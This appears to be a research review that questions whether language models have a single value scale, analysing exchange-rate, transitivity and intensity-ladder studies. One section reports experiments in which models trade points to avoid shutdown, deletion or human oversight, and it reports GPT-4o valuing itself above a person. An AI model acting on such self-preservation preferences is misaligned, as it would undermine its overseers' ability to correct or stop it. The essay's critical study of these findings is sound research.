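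In a 2023 study that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the index across choices about risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews cautions that the study used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which left few opportunities for a contradiction. Another study that Andrews reviews found that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance. In data on people that *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyzes, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP across all 50 of their budgets, though this is a harder test than scoring close to 1 on the index.

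A chooser with no values can also pass the test easily. A model that always spent half its money on each of two goods, whatever the prices, would satisfy GARP, because that split maximizes a standard utility function.

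## Rewording the options and varying their intensity

The tests so far keep the text of each option fixed. Changing the text allows two more tests of whether a model uses a shared value scale. If the model computes a value for a life saved, that value should stay the same when the same rescue is described in other words. And if an option improves, for example by saving two lives instead of one, its value should rise, and the model should choose it at least as often against every other option. A model that relies on local heuristics may fail either test, because a heuristic can depend on a particular word, and "more is better" only applies when both options are of the same kind.

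### From utilities to exchange rates

Researchers also vary amounts in order to turn utilities into prices. Mazeika and colleagues wrote options of the form "N units of X", where X might be people from a certain country whom someone saves from a terminal illness. After fitting a utility to every option, they drew a curve through the utilities for each X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The slope a_X measures how fast utility grows with the amount, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

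The exchange rate between X and Y is the ratio of amounts at which the two curves reach the same height. If both have the same slope a, then

N_Y / N_X = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a),

so the rate is the same at every scale. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the amounts, and Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure per pair. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives from the United States for 1 from Japan. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

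The formula divides by the slope, so exchange rates are sensitive to it. If the gap between the Japanese and American curves is 0.55, one Japanese life is worth about 6 American lives at a slope of 0.3 and about 1.7 at a slope of 1. A model whose choices depend only weakly on how many people an option saves will produce extreme exchange rates even if it hardly distinguishes between nationalities.

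Noise in the utilities adds to the problem. The procedure fits each amount as a separate option, and it sometimes ranks $600,000 above $800,000, although models get such pairs right when asked directly. *Utility Engineering*'s first author has explained that the sums mostly come out in the right order when researchers ask about every pair, and that the team dropped goods whose utilities did not follow a log curve. The good fits for the remaining goods are still informative, because the first step does not force utilities to follow such a curve.

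### Spelling out who dies

In 2025, a pseudonymous researcher reran the released code and argued that models were answering a different question from the one the paper was meant to study. The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. That could mean choosing whom to save, or choosing which of two pieces of news one would rather hear.

The researcher noticed the ambiguity when GPT-4o-mini chose $30 for itself over saving one Muslim from a terminal illness 68% of the time. The model's explanation cited the tangible benefit of the money and gave no sign that taking it would mean letting someone die. This example is unreliable, because the model chose the life almost every time when the options were reversed, and more than 95% of the time when the paper's first author ran the test. The researcher then found that identical requests sometimes returned about 60% for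 the money and sometimes about 90% for the life.

The larger experiment is better evidence. The researcher reworded each option to state what happens to the other group. The original options were 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved. In the reworded version, the model chose between a world where 600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die and a world where 600 Christians die and 500 Muslims live. The table shows how GPT-4o valued one life under each version.

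| One life from this group | Original question | Losses stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the options reworded, the estimated value of one Japanese life fell from about 6.2 American lives to 1.7, and that of one atheist life from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4. The rerun's figure of 6.2, which used the original wording, was already well below the published "roughly 10", so wording doesn't explain all of the uncertainty.

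If the model valued lives on a fixed scale, stating the losses should have left these rates alone. Let s_X(N) be the value of saving N people from group X, and suppose a death counts k times as much as a rescue, in the other direction. The first option is then worth s_X(N) − k × s_Y(M) and the second s_Y(M) − k × s_X(N). The difference is

(1 + k) × (s_X(N) − s_Y(M)).

This is zero at the same numbers of people as before. Stating the losses should make the model more decisive but not move the point of indifference.

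If the news interpretation is right, the rates should change when the question is reworded. The researcher used malaria as an example. Hearing that someone in Nigeria survived malaria is good news, since the disease is common there. Hearing the same about someone in the United States is ambiguous, because it also reveals that they caught a disease that is rare there, and perhaps that there is an outbreak. A model could value both lives equally and still prefer the Nigerian news. In the reworded question, both options mention the same sick people, so neither reveals more about who is sick. We would then expect rates close to 1 from a model that values lives about equally.

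The first author replied that the original prompt was meant to ask about the states of the world that each observation implies, relative to an assumed baseline. A question that makes the outcomes mutually exclusive describes different states, so the utilities need not match. The author also argued that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so learning of cases in one country carries little extra information. In the author's view, the phrase "would otherwise die" in the option text already made the choice exclusive, and adding it had barely changed the results. The researcher answered that the released notebook for the published chart seems to load data from a version without the phrase, and asked why spelling out the exclusivity shrank the gaps so much if the question was already clear.

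On the first author's account, the model may still have one value scale, but the headline claim about how it values lives does not hold. If the utility of "N Americans saved" includes whatever else the model infers about the world, then the figure of 6.2 does not mean that the model values one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless write in the conference version that GPT-4o places the value of lives in the United States "significantly below" that of lives in China.

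The first author also conceded that the models have no single utility function. Letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and the author compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people. On this view, models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but the value they assign depends on how much computation they can use on the question. This hypothesis is weaker than the claim that all choices share one value scale, because it allows a different scale for each way of asking.

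With both wordings, GPT-4o ranked Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States, and it ranked Muslims above atheists and atheists above Christians. But after the rewording, the gap between Japan and the United States shrank by about 70% on a log scale, and the gap between atheists and Christians by about 80%. This result comes from one rewording of one kind of question, on a model from 2024, and we can't tell from the rates alone whether GPT-4o came to care less about nationality or paid more attention to the numbers.

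Other rewordings also cast doubt on the measured order. In a smaller experiment, the same researcher offered GPT-4o-mini extra years of healthy life for "you", for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)" and for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". All three plausibly refer to the same system, yet the model valued the years much more for the first than the second, and much more for the second than the third. The finding that GPT-4o is selfish may therefore depend partly on the word "you". Later exchange-rate measurements found very different values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", though the two phrases describe the same people. Either a rule that favors the kinder-sounding phrase or a scale that bases its values on the connotations of words would produce this gap.

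Letting the model answer "equally good" would help to interpret the gaps that remain. Without that option, a model that considers all lives equal has to name a group, and a slight but steady lean towards one group becomes a large exchange rate if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives. If the model answered "equally good" whenever the two numbers matched, its forced-choice exchange rate would mostly describe how it breaks ties. If it still named a group, the preference would be harder to dismiss.

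### What the published robustness checks cover

The conference version of *Utility Engineering* includes rewording tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions and options into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They asked which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer", and relabeled the options as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. They fitted utilities again for each version and correlated them with the utilities from the other versions. The correlations were high, far above those for randomly generated utilities.

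They also tested whether a long, unrelated task changes the answers. They put a software bug, the relevant code and a request for a fix in the prompt before the preference question. They measured the utilities of seven options at ten points as more of the task appeared. GPT-4o-mini's utilities stayed almost level, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

These results rule out punctuation and the letters A and B as the source of the ranking. The translations are the strongest evidence, because they change every word of the options. But a correlation across a whole set of options is a poor test of exchange rates, because it ignores any uniform stretching of the scale and depends mostly on the options that are far apart.

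A rough calculation shows that utilities can correlate highly across two wordings even when the rates they imply differ a lot. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the slope for lives is 0.3. A change of only 0.39 in the gap between the curves for Japan and the United States would then move the rate between them from 6.2 to 1.7. If a rewording shifted every option by a random amount of about that size, the utilities before and after would still correlate at about 0.97. For comparison, when Mazeika and colleagues had a model play different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

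The checks also don't change the implied situation. A Korean translation of "You save a child from terminal illness" leaves it just as unclear what happens if the model picks the other option. So the checks don't contradict the reframing experiment. The utilities are stable when only the surface form of the question changes, but the distances between them change when the question spells out its consequences.

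### Ladders of seven steps

Rewording tests are open to the objection that the new text means something slightly different. Varying the intensity of an option avoids this objection because the change in meaning is intended and its direction is known. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built the largest test of this kind. They reason that a model that prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version A+ to A, should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its choices form a cycle.

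They started from the 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They dropped outcomes that had no clear direction of improvement, such as careers and books, and outcomes that varied only in number, such as sums of money. For each of the rest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified one property that made the outcome better or worse and wrote six variations of the outcome that differed in that property, which gave a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The example in the instructions went from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

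OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders in three ways:

- It compared every pair of steps in both orders, and a ladder passed if GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order at least 95% of the time. 123 passed.
- It judged ten times whether each step up changed only the intended property. 124 ladders stayed in, but only 9 of them were clean at every step, and the other 115 were inconclusive.
- It ranked all seven steps at once from a shuffled list. 109 ladders came back in exactly the intended order.

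One hundred ladders survived all three. Ajayi and colleagues gave them to 10 models, six of which they ran both with and without reasoning, making 16 configurations. Each model first compared the steps of a ladder with each other. Then it compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 10 times in each order. This produced a curve of seven choice rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per configuration. If the model's values rise along the ladder, its curves should never fall.

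On average, the models ordered the steps correctly in 97.3% of direct comparisons, but only 59.5% of their curves had no dips. The table lists the share of curves with no dips and the share with a statistically significant rising trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a test for an ordered increase across groups.

| Model | No dip, reasoning off | No dip, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
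|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
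| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Someone who doubts that models have a shared value scale would predict the gap between 97.3% and 59.5%. A model can order the steps of one ladder with a simple rule such as "less debt is better than more debt". To keep that order when the steps are compared with unrelated statements, it needs a standard that carries over from one comparison to the next. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

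Intensity does carry over to a large extent, though. Another of their tests fits, for each ladder,

P(choose the ladder step) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c))),

where t is the step from 1 to 7 and γ_c is a term for each comparison statement c. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the seven steps are equally spaced. They fitted it to 80% of the pairs of step and statement and predicted the rest. The predictions had an average AUC of 91.8%. AUC is the chance that the fit gives a higher probability to a randomly drawn answer that favored the ladder step than to one that didn't, so 50% is guessing.

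Shuffling the step numbers gave an average baseline AUC of 66.4%, which is above 50% because some statements are easier to beat than others at any step. Using the correct step numbers raised the AUC to 91.8%, and the improvement was significant on about 95% of ladders. So a single dimension predicts a model's choices within a ladder well, even where some of the curves dip.

This test cannot show that different ladders share a scale, because each ladder is fitted separately. The same 30 statements were compared with all 100 ladders, which allows a stricter test. If there is one scale, a statement worth 2 units more than another against the first ladder should also be worth 2 units more against every other ladder, so a single set of 30 values should fit all the ladders.

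### What a dip means

Whether 59.5% is a bad score depends on what causes the dips, because randomly sampling a model's answers will produce many dips even if its values are perfectly ordered. Suppose a model's true choice rates climb steadily from 20% at the lowest level to 80% at the highest, 10 points at a time, and researchers collect 20 answers per level. Each increase between neighboring levels has about a one in five chance of looking like a decrease, and at least 70% of the curves will contain one or more dips.

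Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at a temperature of 0, which reduces ordinary sampling noise. But ten repeats in the same order are then close to being one answer copied ten times, so choice rates cluster around 0%, 50% and 100%. If a model is almost indifferent, a tiny change in its token scores can flip the answer completely, turning probabilities of 51% on one step and 49% on the next into 100% and 0%. The trend test also treats all 140 answers behind a curve as independent, so it finds significant trends too easily.

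The paper's appendix defines several measures that would help to separate small dips from serious ones. One resamples the answers to estimate how often noise alone would produce a dip, and another counts curves that clearly switch sides more than once. The results tables include neither, but they do include a measure of how closely each curve follows some steadily rising or falling line, which averaged 0.932 out of 1. Most of the dips are therefore probably small compared with the curve's overall movement.

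A real dip is still a problem for any single scale, including a Thurstonian one with unequal variances. If a model picks step 5 over step 4 almost every time and picks step 4 over some statement 90% of the time, moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to pick step 5 over that statement at least 90% of the time. But a dip creates a cycle only if it falls below 50%, and under strict monotonicity a fall from 95% to 90% counts as much as a fall from 90% to 10%.

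GLM-4.5 base had the smallest share of curves free of dips, at 10.1%, yet its curves were nearly the best fit to a steady line of any model's, at 0.964. Ajayi and colleagues explain in an appendix that its trends are strong but run in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with the trend test, which detects only rising trends and found one in 87.4% of its curves. A simpler explanation is that they scored this model from its exact token probabilities. Two exact probabilities are almost never equal, so any wobble counts as a dip, whereas the other models' curves have long stretches at 0% or 100% that hide small wobbles.

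Those stretches also make it easy for a model to pass the test without being sensitive to intensity. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% on all seven steps never dips. Such a curve is legitimate if the whole ladder is worse than the comparison statement, but it provides no evidence that the model's values rise with intensity. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves without a dip, 80.1%, but also the lowest share with a rising trend, 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves therefore neither fell nor rose significantly, and its average curve was notably flat.

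GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, by contrast, had the lowest strict monotonicity score of any model except the base model, but 86.1% of its curves rose significantly, so at least 61% of its curves both rose and dipped. Across the 16 configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.54. The ranking by strict monotonicity partly rewards models for being decisive or unresponsive. A fairer score would use only the curves that start below 50% and end above it, because those are the only ones where the model has to register the change in intensity to get the right answer.

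Opus 4.6 still seems to respond to intensity. Its AUC with reasoning was 96.1%, the highest of all, compared with 75.7% when the steps were shuffled. But the high shuffled baseline is also consistent with a model whose choices depend heavily on which statement the ladder is compared with.

### Reasoning, size and subject

Turning reasoning on raised the share of curves without a dip in all three GPT-5.4 models, by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the standard model without it. Size helped much less. Mini outscored the standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the standard model did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but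 they didn't test this.

The benefit of reasoning is less clear outside the GPT-5.4 family. Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points and Nemotron 2.1, while GLM-4.5 lost 8.8. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a rising trend. So part of the gain may come from reasoning making models more decisive, which flattens their curves. AUC also rose for the GPT-5.4 models, but so did the shuffled baseline for Nano and Mini. The steps added about as much information over that baseline with reasoning as without it for Mini, and only slightly more with reasoning for Nano and the standard model.

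This weakens the case against Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with capability. They measured how well one scale predicts choices among many different outcomes, which a strict count of dips doesn't measure. A large model could improve on their measure without improving on the dip count.

The average share of curves free of dips also varied by subject. Without reasoning, it ranged from 38% for ladders about personal freedom to 68% for ladders about life and species. With reasoning, it ranged from 39% to 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, where people argue about religion and freedom but mostly agree that extinction is bad. They add that noise alone would have affected every subject equally. But religion has only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, while 29 of the 100 are about US politics,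 so one badly written ladder could explain a low score in a small category. The audit left most ladders with at least one doubtful step.

### Trading points against shutdown

*Incoherent Values?* varies the quality of outcomes that mostly happen to other people. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varies the intensity of something that would happen to the model itself. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, with the goal of maximizing its points. Picking 3 also brings an unpleasant consequence, with an intensity from 0 to 10, which the model can avoid by picking 2 and giving up one point. The five consequences are less GPU power, loss of capabilities, shutdown, human oversight, and a chance of deletion. In a sixth scenario, picking 2 earns the model free time.

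If a model weighs the consequence against the points, it should pick 3 when the intensity is low and switch to a lower number once the intensity gets high enough. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in all six scenarios, asking 50 times at each intensity. For each of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, they fitted a logistic curve to the probability of picking 3. The switching point is the intensity at which this probability crosses 50%.

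Intensity had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. The paper reports a switching point between 0 and 10 in 15 of them, but its table lists 16. The effect was significant in all six scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and in none for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.1 responded only to the risk of deletion. It took the three points when the risk was zero and gave them up at any higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion until it reached about 50%.

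Mikaelson and colleagues then sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the response. One was adaptive, meaning a large and smooth change. Four were threshold-based, with a clean switch at some intensity. Another 17 were weak, and 26 showed no trade-off. They count only the five adaptive and threshold-based combinations, or 10.4%, as meaningful preference coherence, and conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

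The label "weak" is misleading. Even a large response could only count as adaptive or threshold-based if it never reversed direction between neighboring intensities. With 50 answers at each intensity, one stray answer can cause a reversal. Sonnet 4.5's response to losing capabilities ran from always picking 3 to never picking it, but was still classified as weak. Of the 17 weak responses, 12 had an effect size above 0.8, the paper's threshold for a large effect. So a majority of the 23 significant responses were strong but uneven, much like the curves of GPT-5.4 Nano.

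The 26 cases without a trade-off are also ambiguous. The prompt explicitly sets the goal of maximizing points, so a model that always picks 3 is following instructions. It might have no preference about shutdown, or it might have one that the instruction outweighs.

The intensity of zero is the more revealing part of the design, because picking 3 then has no downside and any scale that values points should favor it. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown has a switching point of −5.56, which implies that it picked 3 only about 10% of the time even when the prompt said there would be no shutdown. Its curve for free time implies the same at zero free time. GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the words "shutdown" and "free time" rather than to the amount on offer. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Geoff Keeling and colleagues, which Mikaelson and colleagues built on, a game threatened models with pain,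 and some treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

The one adaptive result, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, also needs caution. The prompt for that scenario defines the intensity scale in terms of shutdown, with 10 as "the longest shutdown imaginable", so the smooth response may be to a mixture of both threats, losing capabilities and being shut down.

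Points could serve as a common measure of the threats in this game, allowing a direct test of a shared scale. Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point when the threatened oversight reached an intensity of about 3.8, or when the threatened shutdown reached about 3.0. If both numbers come from one scale, the model should be roughly indifferent between oversight at 3.8 and shutdown at 3.0 when the points are equal. Mikaelson and colleagues tested each threat only against points, so their data show whether a model responds to each threat but not whether it compares the threats with each other.

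One version of the game added that this was the final round. A model that avoids shutdown only so that it can keep earning points should stop avoiding it once there are no more rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o became less averse to losing GPU power, but its switching point for oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8, so it gave up points to avoid much milder oversight than before. Sonnet 4.5 also picked 3 less often in the final round. Planning for later rounds doesn't easily explain these shifts, which suggest that one added sentence can change a model's trade-offs a lot. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer significant, which seems to fit the planning account, but the slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16. The final-round version also had 10 answers per intensity instead of 50, and the smaller sample may fully explain the loss of significance.

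## How choice rules without a common scale can pass the tests

The tests so far have found a lot of consistency and some contradictions. The consistency supports a shared value scale only if a chooser without one would have been less consistent. To check this, we can build choosers without such a scale and run them through the same tests.

### Categories first, amounts second

A chooser might follow two rules. Any number of lives saved beats any sum of money, and within each category more beats less. If the options are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, and $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, the rules put all eight in one strict order, so assigning them the numbers 1 to 8 in that order reproduces every choice. The choices pass every transitivity test, and they stay the same when a researcher swaps the order of the options or adds another one. On the seven-step ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built,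 this chooser's curves would never dip, so it would outscore every language model they tested.

The chooser has no price for a life, but the exchange-rate procedure in *Utility Engineering* would still produce one. If the ranks serve as utilities, N dollars have utility log₁₀ N and N lives have utility 5 + log₁₀ N, so one life has the same utility as $100,000. If the researcher adds $100,000 and $1 million to the list, the lives move up two places and the price of a life rises to $10 million. With amounts spaced like this, the price is always ten times the largest sum on the list. So if an exchange rate keeps rising as the researcher adds larger sums, the chooser may not be trading one thing for the other at all.

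Noise makes the rule a little easier to detect. If the chooser makes a mistake on 5% of its answers, whatever the options, it picks the higher-ranked option 95% of the time in every pair. With 20 answers per pair, the majority will almost always be right, so held-out accuracy stays near 100%. Strong stochastic transitivity also holds, because the rate is the same for every pair. But the Bradley-Terry model adds the distances between options, so if A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 99.7% of the time. The chooser picks A only 95% of the time. Even this mismatch doesn't rule out a scale, because a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a share of coin-flip answers reproduces the chooser exactly if the options are very far apart and one answer in ten is a coin flip.

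Some psychologists think that people often choose without trade-offs. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value, only "covering values" that make options comparable for a particular purpose. In their example, a university chooses between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of research citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. People can avoid this problem by using heuristics that consider one attribute at a time, because these don't require weighing attributes against each other. Walasek and Brown limit their argument to everyday choices, such as between cameras or apartments, and leave aside whether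 people can put a price on things like human dignity.

Someone who believes in a shared scale could reply that the category-first chooser does have one, on which even the largest sum is worth less than a life. The eight options can't settle this. Options with a smaller benefit to life, such as "A stranger lives one day longer" against $10 million, would be more informative. If a model weighs the two, its choice should switch at some point as the extra time gets shorter or the sum gets larger. If it never switches, however short the time or large the sum, there is no evidence that it weighs them.

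### A circle hidden among the categories

The category-first chooser has a consistent order, but a chooser whose rules contradict each other can also do well on the usual measures. For example, a model might put human jobs before wildlife because people come first, wildlife before AI rights because animals can suffer, and AI rights before human jobs because rights come before income. Each rule sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

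Suppose these three categories are among ten, with 10 options in each. Apart from the circle, the categories have a strict order, and so do the options within each category. The only cycles are the triples with one option from each of the three circular categories, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cycles. The 100 options form 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples, so the cycle rate is 0.6%.

Any single ranking must get at least one pair wrong in each of the 1,000 cycles. Each pair from two circular categories belongs to 10 of these cycles, one for each option in the remaining category. A ranking must therefore get at least 1,000 / 10 = 100 pairs wrong. The ranking "jobs, wildlife, AI rights" gets exactly 100 wrong, namely those that pair a job option with an AI rights option. The best single scale therefore predicts 4,850 of the 4,950 pairs, or 98%.

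A chooser could have several such circles. The table compares results for choosers with up to three circles of three categories with GPT-4o's results in *Utility Engineering*. The cycle rate for GPT-4o depends on reading the paper's logarithms as base 10.

| Chooser | Pairs that one scale predicts | Triples that are cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One circle | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| Two circles | 96.0% | 1.2% |
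| Three circles | 93.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | about 2.5% |

The chooser does slightly better than GPT-4o on both measures, even though nine of the chooser's ten categories are in circles. The two figures therefore can't rule out circles in GPT-4o's values. They also don't show that there are any, since noise probably explains many of GPT-4o's misses.

A standard Bradley-Terry fit would do slightly worse than the best ranking. With one circle, the best job option, the best wildlife option and the best AI rights option all win the same number of comparisons, so the fit gives them the same score. The same is true at each lower rank. The fitted scores then do no better than chance on the 300 pairs inside the circle. These pairs cover three pairs of categories, but overall accuracy is still about 97%.

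The menu tests would easily detect the circle if a researcher offered one job option, one wildlife option and one AI rights option together. Each of these always loses to one of the others when the two are offered as a pair, so regularity requires all three to have a probability of zero on the larger menu. The chooser has to pick one of them, so it must violate regularity. But only 1,000 of the 161,700 possible menus of three would reveal this.

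### One scale that measures something else

A chooser can also have a common scale that measures something other than value, such as how pleasant the wording is or how favorably people tend to write about the option. Because it always picks the option with the higher score, it passes every consistency test. Rewording the options may expose a scale based on pleasant wording, since the scores change with the words, but it would do little to expose one based on reputation, since a famous film has the same reputation however the question describes it.

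Jonghyun Jee and Aaron Shaw's study of film preferences, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, is a good test case because public measures of a film's reputation exist. They selected 200 films from a critics' list of 1,000 and a ranking by worldwide box office. Forty films were on both lists, 80 were only on the critics' list and 80 were only on the box office ranking. They tested eight models, one small and one large from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, by showing them two titles with release years and asking which film they preferred. Every model made 20,000 comparisons over five runs, with the films in random order. The procedure first compared every film several times, then concentrated on closely matched films and on the upper part of the ranking.

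All eight models preferred the critics' films to the box office hits, choosing them in 65.6% of direct comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 87.8% for GPT-5.4. In every family, the larger model favored them more, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Fame alone can't explain this, because the median film on the critics' list had about 26,000 votes on IMDb, compared with about 313,000 for the box office hits.

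Jee and Shaw then checked whether reputation predicts the fitted scores. The list a film was on explained 27% of the variation in scores across films and models. Adding the film's era raised this to 30%, the number of IMDb votes to 40.5%, and the IMDb user rating to 54%. A model that only repeats what people have written about films would produce a scale like this, and so would one that judges films by standards it learned from the same writing.

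A film's rank also seems to depend on how familiar the models are with it. *Twenty Years Later*, a Brazilian film from 1984, was on the critics' list but finished near the bottom of the overall ranking, next to *The Angry Birds Movie*. This may be because few people have written about it in English and the title alone suggests little. Jee and Shaw propose repeating the study with plot summaries instead of titles. If a model's preferences stayed the same, they would probably reflect something about the films themselves. If they disappeared, reputation would be the better explanation.

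A scale can look strong on one of the study's consistency tests and weaker on another. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples were cycles, depending on the model. Coin flips would give 25%, and simulations of a Bradley-Terry null for each model gave 16.1% to 19.9%. Jee and Shaw conclude that the models are more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. That is fair, but the low cycle rates mainly show that the models' departures from the scale were not independent noise. The models ran at a temperature of 0 and gave nearly the same answer each time they saw a pair, whereas the simulations draw each answer independently.

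The fitted scores correctly predicted 68.9% to 83.0% of choices on held-out pairs, or 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy that each model's own consistency allowed. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0%, because the procedure deliberately chose many close pairs. Still, the combination of few cycles and many wrong predictions suggests that the departures from the scale have some structure, which could come from rules for particular kinds of films.

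Four of the models ranked films in nearly the same order when asked which they "like more" or which is "closer to your taste" as when asked which they prefer, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When asked which film they would recommend to a general audience, they gave a very different ranking, which had correlations of 0.26 to 0.31 with the ranking by preference. The models can evidently rank the same films by more than one standard, so a consistent ranking doesn't show that they have only one.

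### Can a utility function fit anything?

Some philosophers think that fitting a utility function to choices shows very little. Ajayi and colleagues cite Isaacs (2014), *Duty and knowledge*, for the argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Taken literally, that argument is too strong. The fitting procedure returns scores even for cyclic choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but no utility function can reproduce them.

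A researcher can also remove a cycle by describing the options more finely. For a cycle of life, money and kayak, they can claim that "a kayak, when the alternative is a life" and "a kayak, when the alternative is money" are different options with different values. Splitting the life and the money the same way gives six options in three separate pairs, which a utility function fits perfectly. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes the same problem in studies of animals. If a theory lets value depend on recent events, so that an apple can have one value after an orange and another without it, the theory can explain any choice, and its values add nothing to a list of the events and choices.

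A fit is informative if the researcher fixes the descriptions in advance and tests the fit on new choices. A set of 100 options has 2^4,950, or about 10^1,490, possible patterns of pairwise choices, and only 100!, or about 10^158, of them contain no cycle. A fixed scale therefore rules out nearly all patterns. Predictions also fail in practice. They failed for the random chooser that Mazeika and colleagues simulated, and they failed more than a third of the time for GPT-4o in Tim's test.

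Held-out prediction answers the objection that a scale could fit any set of choices. It doesn't rule out a category-first chooser, because a scale predicts all of that chooser's new choices too. The test can show that the choices follow an order, but not that the chooser computed values to produce that order.

The same limit applies to some evidence from models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity from that activity, to predict the fitted utility of an outcome. For larger models, the probes did about as well as the original fit. But in the category-first chooser, the utility depends only on the category and the amount, both of which are easy to read from a representation of the text. A probe could therefore predict the utilities of a model that never represents value. Hayden and Niv make a similar point about neurons. When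 an experiment has only a few options, neurons that encode which option is present can appear to encode its value.

### How demanding is the test?

Economists have long worried that a chooser may pass a test only because it is easy. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark for budget experiments that simulates consumers who spend their budgets at random and measures the share who fail the test. This share is the test's power against random choice. If random consumers pass 90% of the time, a real consumer's pass is almost no evidence of consistent choice.

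Beatty and Crawford (2011) combine power with the pass rate in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, using a measure of predictive success from the economist Reinhard Selten:

m = r − a,

where r is the share of choosers who pass and a is the share of all possible choices that would pass. A score near 1 means that nearly everyone passes a test that rules out nearly everything. A score near 0 means that the theory does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse. When they applied the measure to data on household spending, it substantially changed how successful the theory looked.

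The same measure applies to transitivity tests. If a model passes on every triple, r is 1 and a is 0.75, so m is only 0.25. On sets of seven options, a is 0.0024. The five models that Wasson and colleagues tested on moral violations passed on 36 of 60 such sets, so m is about 0.60. Passing on only some of the seven-option sets can therefore be better evidence for an order than passing on every triple.

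But random choice is as weak a baseline here as it was for held-out accuracy. It is more useful to ask how often a test would detect a chooser that uses local heuristics. A transitivity test would never detect the category-first chooser, because its choices contain no cycles. A researcher would need about 480 random triples for a 95% chance of finding at least one cycle from the chooser with one hidden circle. Finding one would not be enough to identify the circle, because a noisy chooser with a single scale would also produce a few cycles.

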